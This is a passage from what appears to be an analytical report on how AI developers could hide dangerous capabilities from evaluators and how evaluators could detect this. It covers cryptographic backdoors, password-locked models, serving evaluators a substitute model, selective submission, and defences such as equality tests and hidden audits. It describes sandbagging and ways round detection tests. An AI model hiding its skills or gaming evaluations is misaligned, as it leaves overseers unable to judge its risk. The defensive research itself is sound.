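Most familiar models don't meet these conditions. Even an ordinary classifier with ten categories doesn't easily meet them, because its later layers must reduce many values to ten, so the demonstration used a model that outputs a description of each picture instead of a category. Language models normally don't qualify because developers train the first layer along with the rest.

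Even unlimited computing power wouldn't let an evaluator detect the backdoor, because an exhaustive search would find pairs of colliding inputs in honest models of this type too. The developer has only arranged to know about collisions that such models have anyway.

### Attempts on ordinary image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 tried to extend white-box undetectability to image classifiers trained in the normal way. This is difficult because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training produces, so there is nothing exact to compare a backdoored model with.

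*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) compares the backdoored model with a reference made by adding random noise to a trained classifier's weights. The paper shows that the reference makes the same decisions as the original classifier if those decisions weren't too close to call. It then proves that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from the reference, assuming that Sparse PCA is computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that random-looking data varies slightly more in one hidden direction.

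The rest of their evidence comes from experiments on three architectures, in which the trigger worked more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The backdoor reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Three published detectors did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some configurations but not reliably.

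Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that training doesn't naturally produce the noisy reference model. A test that recognised the added noise would not contradict the theorem, though it would also flag harmless noisy models. Their own method amplifies directions that a network has already learned to tell two categories apart. It had high success rates with negligible loss of accuracy, and none of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoor is undetectable, so a better detector could still find it.

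### Backdoors taught by example

When a developer hides a skill by fine-tuning, as in the password experiments, the model learns the trigger from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor taught this way cannot have the protection of a cryptographic key.

A backdoor contains a rule V that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. If V reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, the training procedure has learned V from those examples. A defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn V too. The developer therefore cannot use labels alone to teach the model a rule that is too hard for any such defender to learn.

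Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and each rule had a secret key. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the backdoored models learned to separate triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both the models and the reconstruction stayed at chance, about 50%. The models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

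This is of limited help to an evaluator, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko does not show how to get them or how to tell that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, an existing search tool found usable examples when the trigger was a combination of up to about eight strings, but the tool had been given the output the backdoor would produce. If the lock is a simple password, an evaluator who has one unlocked prompt can see the password in it and doesn't need a theorem.

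The result implies that a developer cannot create a cryptographic lock by fine-tuning on cleverly labelled examples. It would have to edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. A frontier developer could do either because it controls its whole training process, but both methods take unusual expertise and would be harder to pass off as an accident of training.

### From altered inputs to hidden skills

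None of these papers considers a dangerous-capability evaluation. The table shows what each backdoor would let its owner do and which honest model the backdoored model resembles.

| Result | Honest model it resembles | What the trigger does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier, seen only through queries | Changes the answer | Proved, assuming one-way functions |
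| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | A network with one random hidden layer | Changes the answer | Proved, assuming hard lattice problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | An obfuscated language model | Switches to a second model | Proved, assuming obfuscation and hidden messages |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A deep network with a frozen random first layer | Makes two inputs collide | Undetectability proved outright |
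| Choudhary and colleagues | An image classifier with added noise | Forces a chosen category | Proved, assuming Sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | A normally trained image classifier | Forces a chosen category | Conjectured and tested |

The signature result seems to carry over most easily. If a locked model needed a valid signature instead of a password, an evaluator without a customer's account could not bring out the hidden skill with any number of questions. But a developer that controls the service could hide the skill without cryptography, by answering the evaluator from a different model. The theorem therefore adds little to what an evaluator with black-box access should already fear.

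Statistical undetectability cannot hide a skill at all, if the honest model lacks it. Let K(M) equal 1 when some reasonable prompt would get model M past the danger threshold. For a locked model K is always 1. If its weights are within a distance ε of the honest model's, every property of the two models has nearly the same probability, including this one:

Pr[K(honest model) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε

So the honest model would almost certainly be dangerous too, and the developer could not claim that its model resembles a harmless one. The frozen-layer theorem avoids this problem only because honest networks already contain the colliding inputs. When a proof instead limits the detector's computing power, a weak model and a locked one could differ in K and still be indistinguishable by any efficient test, because working out K could mean searching an astronomical number of prompts. The obfuscated language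 model is therefore the only result here that comes close to covering a hidden skill.

The theorems require a backdoored model to match the product of a specified honest procedure. A dishonest developer's task is easier in one respect, because a locked model only has to look like some honest weaker model. Each frontier model is nearly one of a kind, so outsiders don't know what the weights of that weaker model should look like. The objection to added noise is also less forceful here, since a developer could add noise to every model it submits and say that this protects its trade secrets.

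On the other hand, a developer that locked more than a narrow subject would have to explain why its model performs like a much smaller one despite taking as much computing to train as the best models.

An evaluator can also succeed either by finding evidence of a lock or by bringing out the hidden skill without understanding the lock, as researchers did when they fine-tuned password-locked models on a few correct answers. A backdoor that nobody can detect might still break under fine-tuning, and the 2022 paper leaves open how far its white-box backdoors could survive further training. A backdoor can also be hard to trigger but still detectable. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, nobody without the key can efficiently bring out the hidden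 behaviour, even with the weights, but the model is not fully undetectable to someone who inspects them. To be safe from an evaluator with access to the weights, a developer would need a model that protects the backdoor from both detection and activation, and none of these proofs provides both for a language model trained and released in the usual way.

A clean inspection of the weights therefore does not prove that nothing is hidden. Inspection is still worth doing, because a developer that cheats is more likely to use ordinary fine-tuning than any method in the table, and the known locks made by fine-tuning are fairly easy to open.

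### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors are impossible to detect, a defender could instead try to remove any that might be present. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Some defenses against these backdoors build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. The program then adds 77 and 65 to get 42. Each of the three questions looks random, so a fault planted at 17 + 25 has no effect. If the program is wrong on 15% of inputs, the chance that at least one of the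 three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function with a few dominant components, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender needs only black-box access. For linear functions, the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In the basic version, however, small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

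The method works only if the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with random samples, and the correct answers have a simple structure that the defender knows in advance. The 2022 paper describes another defense, which adds noise to the inputs and averages the answers. It needs less structure but stops only triggers that change the input by less than the noise does.

A model with a locked capability does not meet the accuracy condition. The loan model is right on nearly all inputs and wrong on a few triggered ones, while a locked model does badly on the whole test unless the trigger is present. Cleaning the locked model would at best make it reliably weak, so the evaluator would learn nothing about how well it performs when unlocked.

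The idea could help more against a model that is competent in general but fails questions it recognises from a known test, such as WordMill's model, which was trained to fail one persuasion benchmark. An evaluator could try to replace each test question with several ordinary-looking ones whose answers together determine the answer to the original. This has been proven to work for arithmetic, but nobody has the necessary formula for chemistry or hacking, so the evaluator would have to check that the substitute questions together answer the original.

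Cleaning could also be useful if users received only the cleaned, weak model. The low score would then be accurate for the model people could use, whether or not the original had a lock. This would require someone other than the developer to control which model answers users' requests.

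## Submitting a different system from the one users get

A developer that runs its own service chooses which system answers each request, so it can give the evaluator a different system from the one its customers use. This takes much less skill than building a backdoor, and inspecting the product's weights won't expose it, because the developer hasn't tampered with them.

### The parts of a hosted model

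When a customer's software requests a model by name, the developer's computers assemble a configuration to respond. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the usual parts: the weights, system prompts (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text), software that looks up documents, misuse filters, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Routing software then assigns each request to a configuration.

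A developer could lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by changing almost any part of the system around it. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse on questions about dangerous subjects when researchers told them to, so adding one line to the system prompt for an evaluator's account might be enough. A tighter token limit would cut off long hacking attempts, and the router could send an evaluator's requests to a smaller model.

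The developer can also treat every account alike but change the system after the test. Pre-release evaluators are especially exposed to this, because they test an early version through a special API and then have to judge whether the released product is the same system.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a company submitting one model and releasing another involves LMArena, a public leaderboard also called Chatbot Arena. Visitors write a prompt, see two anonymous answers, and vote on which is better. LMArena turns the votes into a rating for each model. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, an entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

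Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena wrote expressive answers full of emojis. Users soon noticed that the public version didn't, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The explanation was in Meta's fine print, which described the entry as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", according to a report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database.

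In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. In the same statement, LMArena released more than 2,000 head-to-head results, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard, and changed its rules. By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd, although The Decoder (2025) cautioned that the score differences between models were often marginal.

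Meta's spokeswoman replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". The company had labelled the entry as experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

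Ferrara classifies the case as a defeat device with a metadata trigger, since requests from LMArena went to a different model. The example is borderline because Meta had entered the model under its own name, so no software had to recognise a test, and anyone who read the fine print could learn of the difference.

Outsiders could spot the mismatch because LMArena's visitors had seen one model's answers and Meta had published the other model. A mismatch would be harder to spot in a confidential test for dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator's transcripts stay private and a model that scores low need not have a distinctive style that customers would notice was missing from the released version.

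### Testing many variants and reporting one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 release, or 43 counting those on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

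This practice inflates scores even if the variants are equally good. Each rating is an estimate β̂ from a limited number of votes, so some come out too high by luck. For N variants with the same true skill β,

E[ max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N) ] > β whenever N ≥ 2

If luck shifts each score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical models will on average be about 20 points too high.

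Singh and colleagues checked this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, and a company with many entries can exploit such gaps. The size of the gain from more entries is less certain, because Singh and colleagues report about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary but about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

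Chatbot Arena called the criticism misleading and said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, according to a press report reposted by the Nexa Center. That rule prevents substitution if LMArena enforces it, but it doesn't remove selection bias, because the company can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

All these companies wanted high scores. Their conduct is evidence that developers will use the freedom a test gives them, but not that any developer has lowered a danger score this way. The same methods work equally well for lowering scores, since a developer could pick the lowest of 27 scores as easily as the highest.

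### What a model name refers to

Substitution would be easier to prove if a model's name always referred to the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it does using the system_fingerprint field in OpenAI's API responses, which OpenAI described as identifying the configuration behind each response. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. Every request used the same prompt, account and random seed, with the temperature at zero, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

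| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 19% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 15% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7% | 223 |

Model names with dates are supposed to refer to fixed snapshots, and researchers commonly treat them that way, but even the dated name with the fewest fingerprints had 37. The fingerprint field does carry some information. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, as expected, because OpenAI's documentation says gpt-4o points to that snapshot. Two of the other snapshots shared none with any other name.

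A new fingerprint may reflect a different type of chip rather than a change in the model's abilities, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not measure whether the answers changed. OpenAI has never published exactly what the fingerprint field covers, now marks it as deprecated, and leaves it out of its newer API. The field would be little use against a dishonest developer because the developer writes it.

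Developers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Researchers who had tested the model shortly before could not tell whether their findings still applied. In December 2025 xAI's Grok was reported to produce sexualised images of minors. It remained unclear which version had produced them and which version xAI had deployed as a fix.

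Constant changes to AI systems make it easier for a developer to hide cheating. An evaluator who finds that the system has changed since the test learns very little, because an honest developer's system would have changed too. If two accounts get different answers, the developer can point to a gradual rollout, an experiment on some users, regional rules or a shortage of chips, any of which might be true. Volkswagen kept regulators busy for a year with technical explanations, even though it had far fewer possible causes to cite.

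Ristea and Mavroudis also describe a "concealed update", in which a developer changes the system and tunes the new version to give the old answers to the questions the developer expects a checker to ask. The developer can then claim that the model is unchanged, and repeating the original test will not reveal the change.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An evaluator who can't see the configuration can still compare outputs from the submitted system with outputs from the one users get. Language models answer with some randomness, so two different answers to the same question don't show that the systems differ. But with enough answers from each, the evaluator can test whether a single model is likely to have produced both sets.

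Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for customers who buy access to an open-weight model from a hosting company. The customer collects one set of answers from the hosting company and another from a trusted copy of the weights. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, k(y, y′) counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

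D = average k within set A + average k within set B − 2 × (average k between A and B)

If one model produced both sets, an answer from A should resemble those in B as much as the others in A, so D should be close to zero. If the models differ, answers usually match better within a set than across sets, and D is positive. To test whether chance could explain D, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the sets came from different distributions.

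Gao and colleagues tested models by having them continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for up to 50 tokens. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught about three-quarters of the altered models. The alterations were watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation. When one model replaced another entirely, the test caught it every time except within the Llama family, where it caught 75% to 76% of the swaps they report. This exception matters because a developer looking for a plausible weaker substitute would probably choose a smaller model from the same family.

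The test also detected fine-tuning. More than half the time, it could distinguish the original Llama model from one fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data were computer code and the test used Wikipedia. A developer that fine-tuned a special version for evaluators might therefore cause detectable changes even in answers unrelated to the hidden skill.

In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered Llama models. It flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differed from Meta's published weights as much as a different model would. The test doesn't identify the cause, and an error in the serving software could have the same effect as deliberate cost-cutting. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

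### How substitution escapes the tests

A provider that expects an audit can make a substitution much harder to detect by replacing the model for only some requests, or by using a quantised version of it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a provider that did both. When the quantised model answered 20% of requests, Gao's test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is the same as its false-alarm rate. The paper also reports that classifiers trained to recognise a quantised model's writing were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy.

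Asking a model what it is doesn't help much, because the provider can use the system prompt to make it give another name. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model, are stronger evidence, but many providers don't reveal them, and the auditor needs the genuine model's weights for comparison. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and suggested secure hardware instead.

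A test strict enough to catch small substitutions may also flag honest providers that merely use different software. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services with randomness turned off and never got exactly the same output as from their own copy of the model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this with the observation that an honest difference in settings shifts all the answers together, whereas partial substitution leaves a few odd ones. The auditor runs each answer through the weights of the claimed model and calculates

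z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal (negative log probability) of the token at position t under the model, Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that position, and σₜ² is its variance. The auditor picks the single temperature that brings the z values closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still have z above 3. The service fails the test if there are more of these answers than honest settings would normally produce.

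On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate of *API-TAIL*'s method was at most 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. Under the same calibration, two older tests, including Gao's, detected no substitution in the main short-answer trials. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL*'s method never detected it at 10% of requests and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. The same release was much easier to detect when another company served it, so detection depended on how the substitute was served as well as on which model it was.

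*KBF* (2026) reports that, in its main trial, its method detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 services and wrongly rejected none of the 16 honest controls. The method compares a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API, so it doesn't need the model's weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test to investigate such resellers and found that the model one of them sold as GPT-5 differed from the official one. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

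### When the developer is the suspect

These audits compare what a middleman serves with the original model. A reseller's customer can use the developer's API as the reference, but an evaluator who suspects the developer can't rely on that API and usually doesn't have the weights of a closed model to compare against instead.

The evaluator can still compare the developer's service with itself by sending the same prompts from its official account and from an ordinary customer's account, or before and after the release, and applying a test like Gao's to the two sets of answers. This would be cheap and would have a good chance of exposing a developer that gave evaluators an entirely different model.

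Comparing how the two accounts continue Wikipedia articles would not expose a developer that treated the accounts differently only on dangerous subjects. The continuations would match if the router sent only questions about pathogens to a weaker model. The evaluator would have to ask the dangerous questions themselves, and on the customer's account these might trigger misuse filters that the developer had openly removed for the official test. CAISI, for example, sometimes receives models with weakened guardrails. The answers would then differ for a legitimate reason, which the test could not distinguish from cheating. It would be more useful to compare success rates on the same tasks, with refusals counted separately.

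### Choosing a convenient model

A developer can also get a low score on a danger test without disguising anything, by training several acceptable models and choosing the one that scores lowest. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of choice in models that use tables of data to make predictions, such as whether a loan applicant will repay.

Many such models are almost equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases. If L(f) is the error of model f on data it has not seen, and L* is the error of the best model, the acceptable models are those with

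L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L*

Chou and colleagues define soft manipulation as trying many reasonable training choices and keeping an acceptable model that gives the desired answer. Hard manipulation means editing the model's parameters directly.

The researchers trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each of four datasets and set ε at 1%. For 48.5% of the people in a German credit dataset, at least one acceptable model reversed the decision of the model that a neutral analyst would have chosen. The share was 38.4% for predictions of re-arrest, 12.8% for an American credit dataset and 4.6% for predictions of income. Requiring the models to do well on several measures at once lowered these figures, but none fell to zero. Hard manipulation could reverse all but one of the decisions they examined.

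Totals and averages can also change, which is more relevant to a test score. In a study of California wildfires, the neutral model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth to climate change, while estimates from equally acceptable models ranged from −11% to 48%.

The table shows what an auditor would catch, according to Chou and colleagues, as the developer discloses more.

| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters | Convenient choice of model |
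|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and permission to query the model | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and the training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| The above, and a plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

An auditor who has the data and code can detect an edited model, because running the code produces the model as it was before the edit. If the developer instead picked a convenient model from several candidates, the auditor can't detect this by running the code, which produces the chosen model but leaves no record of the rejected ones. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards and found no setting that requires developers to register a plan in advance.

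They did not test language models, and no company can afford to train thousands of frontier models from scratch. But a company doesn't have to, because, as Singh and colleagues point out, developers usually finish with several candidates that differ only in the last stages of training and perform similarly overall.

A developer can benefit from testing several candidate models and submitting the lowest scorer, even if the candidates differ only by luck. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it completes at least half of 100 hacking tasks, and each candidate has a 55% chance of completing any task. A single candidate has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50. With ten candidates, there is about a 76% chance that at least one will. An evaluator can remove most of this advantage by testing the submitted model again on new tasks, because its luck on the first set won't affect its score on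 the second.

Retesting doesn't help if the chosen model really is worse at hacking. The low score is then accurate, as long as users get the same model and nobody can easily restore the skill. The deception begins when the developer submits the weakest candidate and releases a stronger one under the same name. The developer could argue that the two differ no more than any two versions of its product do, which might be true because product names refer to systems so loosely.

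Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions of products that change constantly, so that a dispute concerns the model in use at the time. An evaluator could ask a developer to do the same, and to report how many candidates it tested and their scores. An investigator could then rerun the evaluation later on a stored copy, but would still have to establish that this copy had answered users' requests.

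## Test queries the developer cannot recognise

A defeat device needs some sign that a test is under way. If an evaluator removes every such sign, the device has to treat tests and ordinary use alike, no matter how well it would resist inspection. A hidden probe is a test query that the developer cannot tell apart from ordinary use. Emissions tests on ordinary roads use the same idea.

How much a device can achieve depends on how recognisable the tests are. Hold the task fixed, and let P and Q be the distributions of everything else the developer's systems can observe, P in tests and Q in ordinary use. Let f be the model's chance of success given those observations. Then

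| E_P[f] − E_Q[f] | ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV is again the total variation distance, the best detector's gap in alarm rates. If the best possible detector flags 30% of probes and 10% of customers' requests, no device can open a gap of more than 20 points between the two.

### Removing the cues

Known questions are the easiest cue to remove, because the evaluator can write new ones and never reuse them. The account is harder to disguise, even if the evaluator signs up as a customer. Uber identified city officers partly by their payment cards, and an AI developer also sees network addresses and account opening dates. A burst of hacking requests just before a scheduled assessment looks suspicious whichever account sends it.

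Format and tone are the cues that evaluators most easily overlook. Benchmark questions tend to be complete and tidy, while real users make typing errors, leave things out and come back with complaints. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use, and one of their questions concerns spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone and follow-ups that react to the last answer.

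An evaluator could make a test more realistic by taking a genuine conversation and having the model under test rewrite the last few replies, but this leaves traces of the original model. Li and colleagues found that conversations held with Claude models looked more like real use than those held with GPT or Gemini models, and the difference persisted after another model had regenerated the last nine messages.

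A test query's subject can't be disguised completely. Few customers ask how to modify a pathogen, so a developer could make its model answer all such questions badly and lose little business. The low test score would then be accurate for the public service, because customers would get the same weak answers. But it would still mislead anyone worried about stolen weights, or about a stronger version that the developer sells to selected clients.

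Hidden probes are also possible only after release. Before then, there is no ordinary customer traffic to mix them with, and the developer can tell that every request through an evaluator's special API is a test.

### Hiding which answers count

A regulator that orders an audit usually has to announce it, because it needs the company's cooperation. Godinot and colleagues therefore let the company know about the audit and see a long list of questions, but hide which of its answers the auditor will read.

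Their example is a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor compares approval rates for two groups of people, and the company fails if the rates differ by more than a permitted amount. To catch a company that alters its answers, the auditor mixes in some check queries, for which it already knows the classifier's true answer. It might have got that answer earlier through the company's public service, or paid outsiders to label the cases. The probability of catching an alteration is

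P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of answers in the audit, m the number the company has altered, k the number of check queries, and q the probability that the company can't tell a check query from any other. If it can tell, it can take care to answer that query honestly. Each check query exposes an alteration with probability qm/n, and the company escapes detection only if none of the k queries exposes one.

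In an audit of 400 answers with 20 check queries that the company cannot recognise (q = 1), the auditor catches a company that alters two answers with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If the company alters forty, the probability rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Two alterations can be enough to hide a small unfairness, so a company that knows the questions will usually avoid detection. The auditor could add check queries, but each needs a trustworthy answer from another source. Godinot and colleagues instead try to make the company alter more answers.

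An auditor can use private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a record from a database without its owner learning which one. The auditor makes a list with a one for the record it wants and a zero for every other record, then encrypts the list. The encryption allows the company that owns the database to multiply each record by its matching number and add up the results without decrypting anything. Every record except the wanted one is multiplied by zero, so the total is that record, still encrypted, and only the auditor has the key. Because the company processes every record in the same way and can't read the list, it doesn't learn which record the auditor chose.

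The audit then has three steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set of N questions.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to those answers.
3. The auditor picks n questions at random and privately retrieves the answers to those alone.

The auditor sees no more of the model's behaviour than in an ordinary audit, which may make the arrangement easier for a company to accept. Retrieval is also fast, taking about an eighth of a second per query with a one-gibibyte database.

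The company now has to make the whole candidate set look fair, because the auditor could draw any part of it. Let D be the amount by which the true gap exceeds the permitted one, and let n_min and N_min be the sizes of the smaller group in the audit and in the candidate set. With a known audit, the company needs to change about D × n_min answers. With a hidden one, the number that would let it pass with probability 1 − δ is

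m = ( D + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min) ) × N_min

The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky draw. Suppose the auditor draws 400 questions from 2,000, the groups are equal in size and D is one percentage point. To have a 95% chance of passing, the company then needs 220 alterations instead of two.

Most of that increase comes from the margin. The chance of detection depends on the share of answers altered, and enlarging the candidate set raises the number of alterations without raising that share. A company willing to accept an even chance of passing could drop the margin and alter 10 answers out of 2,000. That is half a percent, the same share as two in 400, so the alterations would be no easier to detect. The protocol therefore works best against a company for which failing the audit would be very damaging.

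Godinot and colleagues tried the method on three public datasets, covering credit card defaults, predictions of reoffending (COMPAS) and hate speech (HateDay). They trained ordinary classifiers, assumed that the company wanted to hide half its unfairness, and let the auditor draw half the candidate set. The table gives three of their seven cases, with 50 check queries and q = 0.8.

| Dataset and groups | Alterations, known audit | Alterations, hidden audit | Chance of detection, known | Chance of detection, hidden |
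|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection rates are calculated from the formula, not measured in simulated attempts to cheat. They nearly double because of the set-up. In these cases the safety margin is larger than the permitted gap, so the company removes all of its unfairness, which takes twice the share of alterations needed to remove half. In the hate-speech data, one group makes up only 8% of the candidate set and there is little unfairness to hide, so a cheating company would almost always escape detection under either method.

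### From fairness to dangerous skills

Cost is one obstacle to using this protocol in a dangerous-capability evaluation. A loan classifier can answer thousands of questions almost for free, but a single attempt at a simulated network attack can use 100 million tokens. Running a candidate set five times the size of the test costs five times as much as running the test alone.

More importantly, the protocol hides which answers count, but the developer still knows it is being tested. A developer that wants a low score can have a weaker model answer every candidate question, without working out which ones matter. The random draw doesn't expose this, so only the check queries can detect it.

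Test queries that the developer cannot recognise are hard to write for a hidden capability. The evaluator may know the right answer to a chemistry question but not whether the model can produce it. A wrong answer doesn't settle this, because a model without the skill would also give one. The only decisive comparison is with a success that the evaluator has seen elsewhere, for example through a customer's account.

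With such successes, though, manipulation is easier to detect for evaluators of capability than for auditors of fairness. In the earlier hacking example, lowering the score from 70% to 49% means failing 30% of the tasks the model can do. If the evaluator has already seen the model complete five of those tasks through an ordinary account, the chance that it fails at least one of the five in the official test is 1 − 0.7⁵, about 83%.

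A single failure proves little, however, because a model doesn't succeed every time at a task it can do. If a model with no defeat device completes each of the five tasks 90% of the time, it will fail at least one of them in 41% of tests. The evaluator would have to run each task repeatedly, both in the official test and through the ordinary account, and compare the success rates.

Godinot and colleagues also discuss a stronger design, in which the model runs on encrypted questions that the company cannot read. This would hide the content of the test as well as the choice of answers. But encrypted computation is slow and often requires changes to the model, and they consider it too restrictive in practice.

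### Varying one cue at a time

An evaluator that cannot remove every cue can try to find out which one matters. Ferrara proposes a protocol for this called Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing. The evaluator keeps the task fixed and changes one kind of cue at a time, following the five kinds of trigger in Ferrara's classification.

In a test of hacking skill, the evaluator might first rewrite a neatly formatted task as a rambling message, then restore the wording and send the task from a customer's account, then restore the account and present the writer as a network administrator instead of a researcher. Testing five kinds of cue this way gives five numbers, each measuring how much performance changed. For a model with no defeat device, Ferrara expects all five to be small and about the same size. One large number would suggest that a device responds to the corresponding cue. The method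 needs only API access, so outsiders could use it on models whose weights they can't get.

Ferrara presents the protocol as a research proposal and has not tested it. One practical problem is that random variation can cause false alarms. With runs of 100 tasks, luck alone can produce a ten-point difference in 18% of comparisons. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in five separate comparisons is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%. Using 1,000 attempts on each side would nearly eliminate false alarms at the ten-point level, but would cost ten times as much.

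Ferrara acknowledges that the protocol would miss a device whose trigger lies outside the five kinds. The protocol can be used to identify what a device responds to, but not how it works or who inserted it. A device that responds to any one of several cues would be harder still to find. If either the evaluator's account or a benchmark-style layout can switch it on, changing only one has no effect because the other keeps the device active. Volkswagen's software worked this way, staying in test mode while the car's progress matched any of several official tests. An evaluator can guard against this by starting with a request that looks entirely ordinary and adding cues until performance drops.

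A developer could also watch for the protocol itself, since few customers send the same hacking task in five slightly different forms. Ferrara expects devices that detect such probing to appear eventually.

### Covert tests through ordinary accounts

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling their developers. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, its staff chose the four most popular, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, based on usage statistics. Staff randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid.

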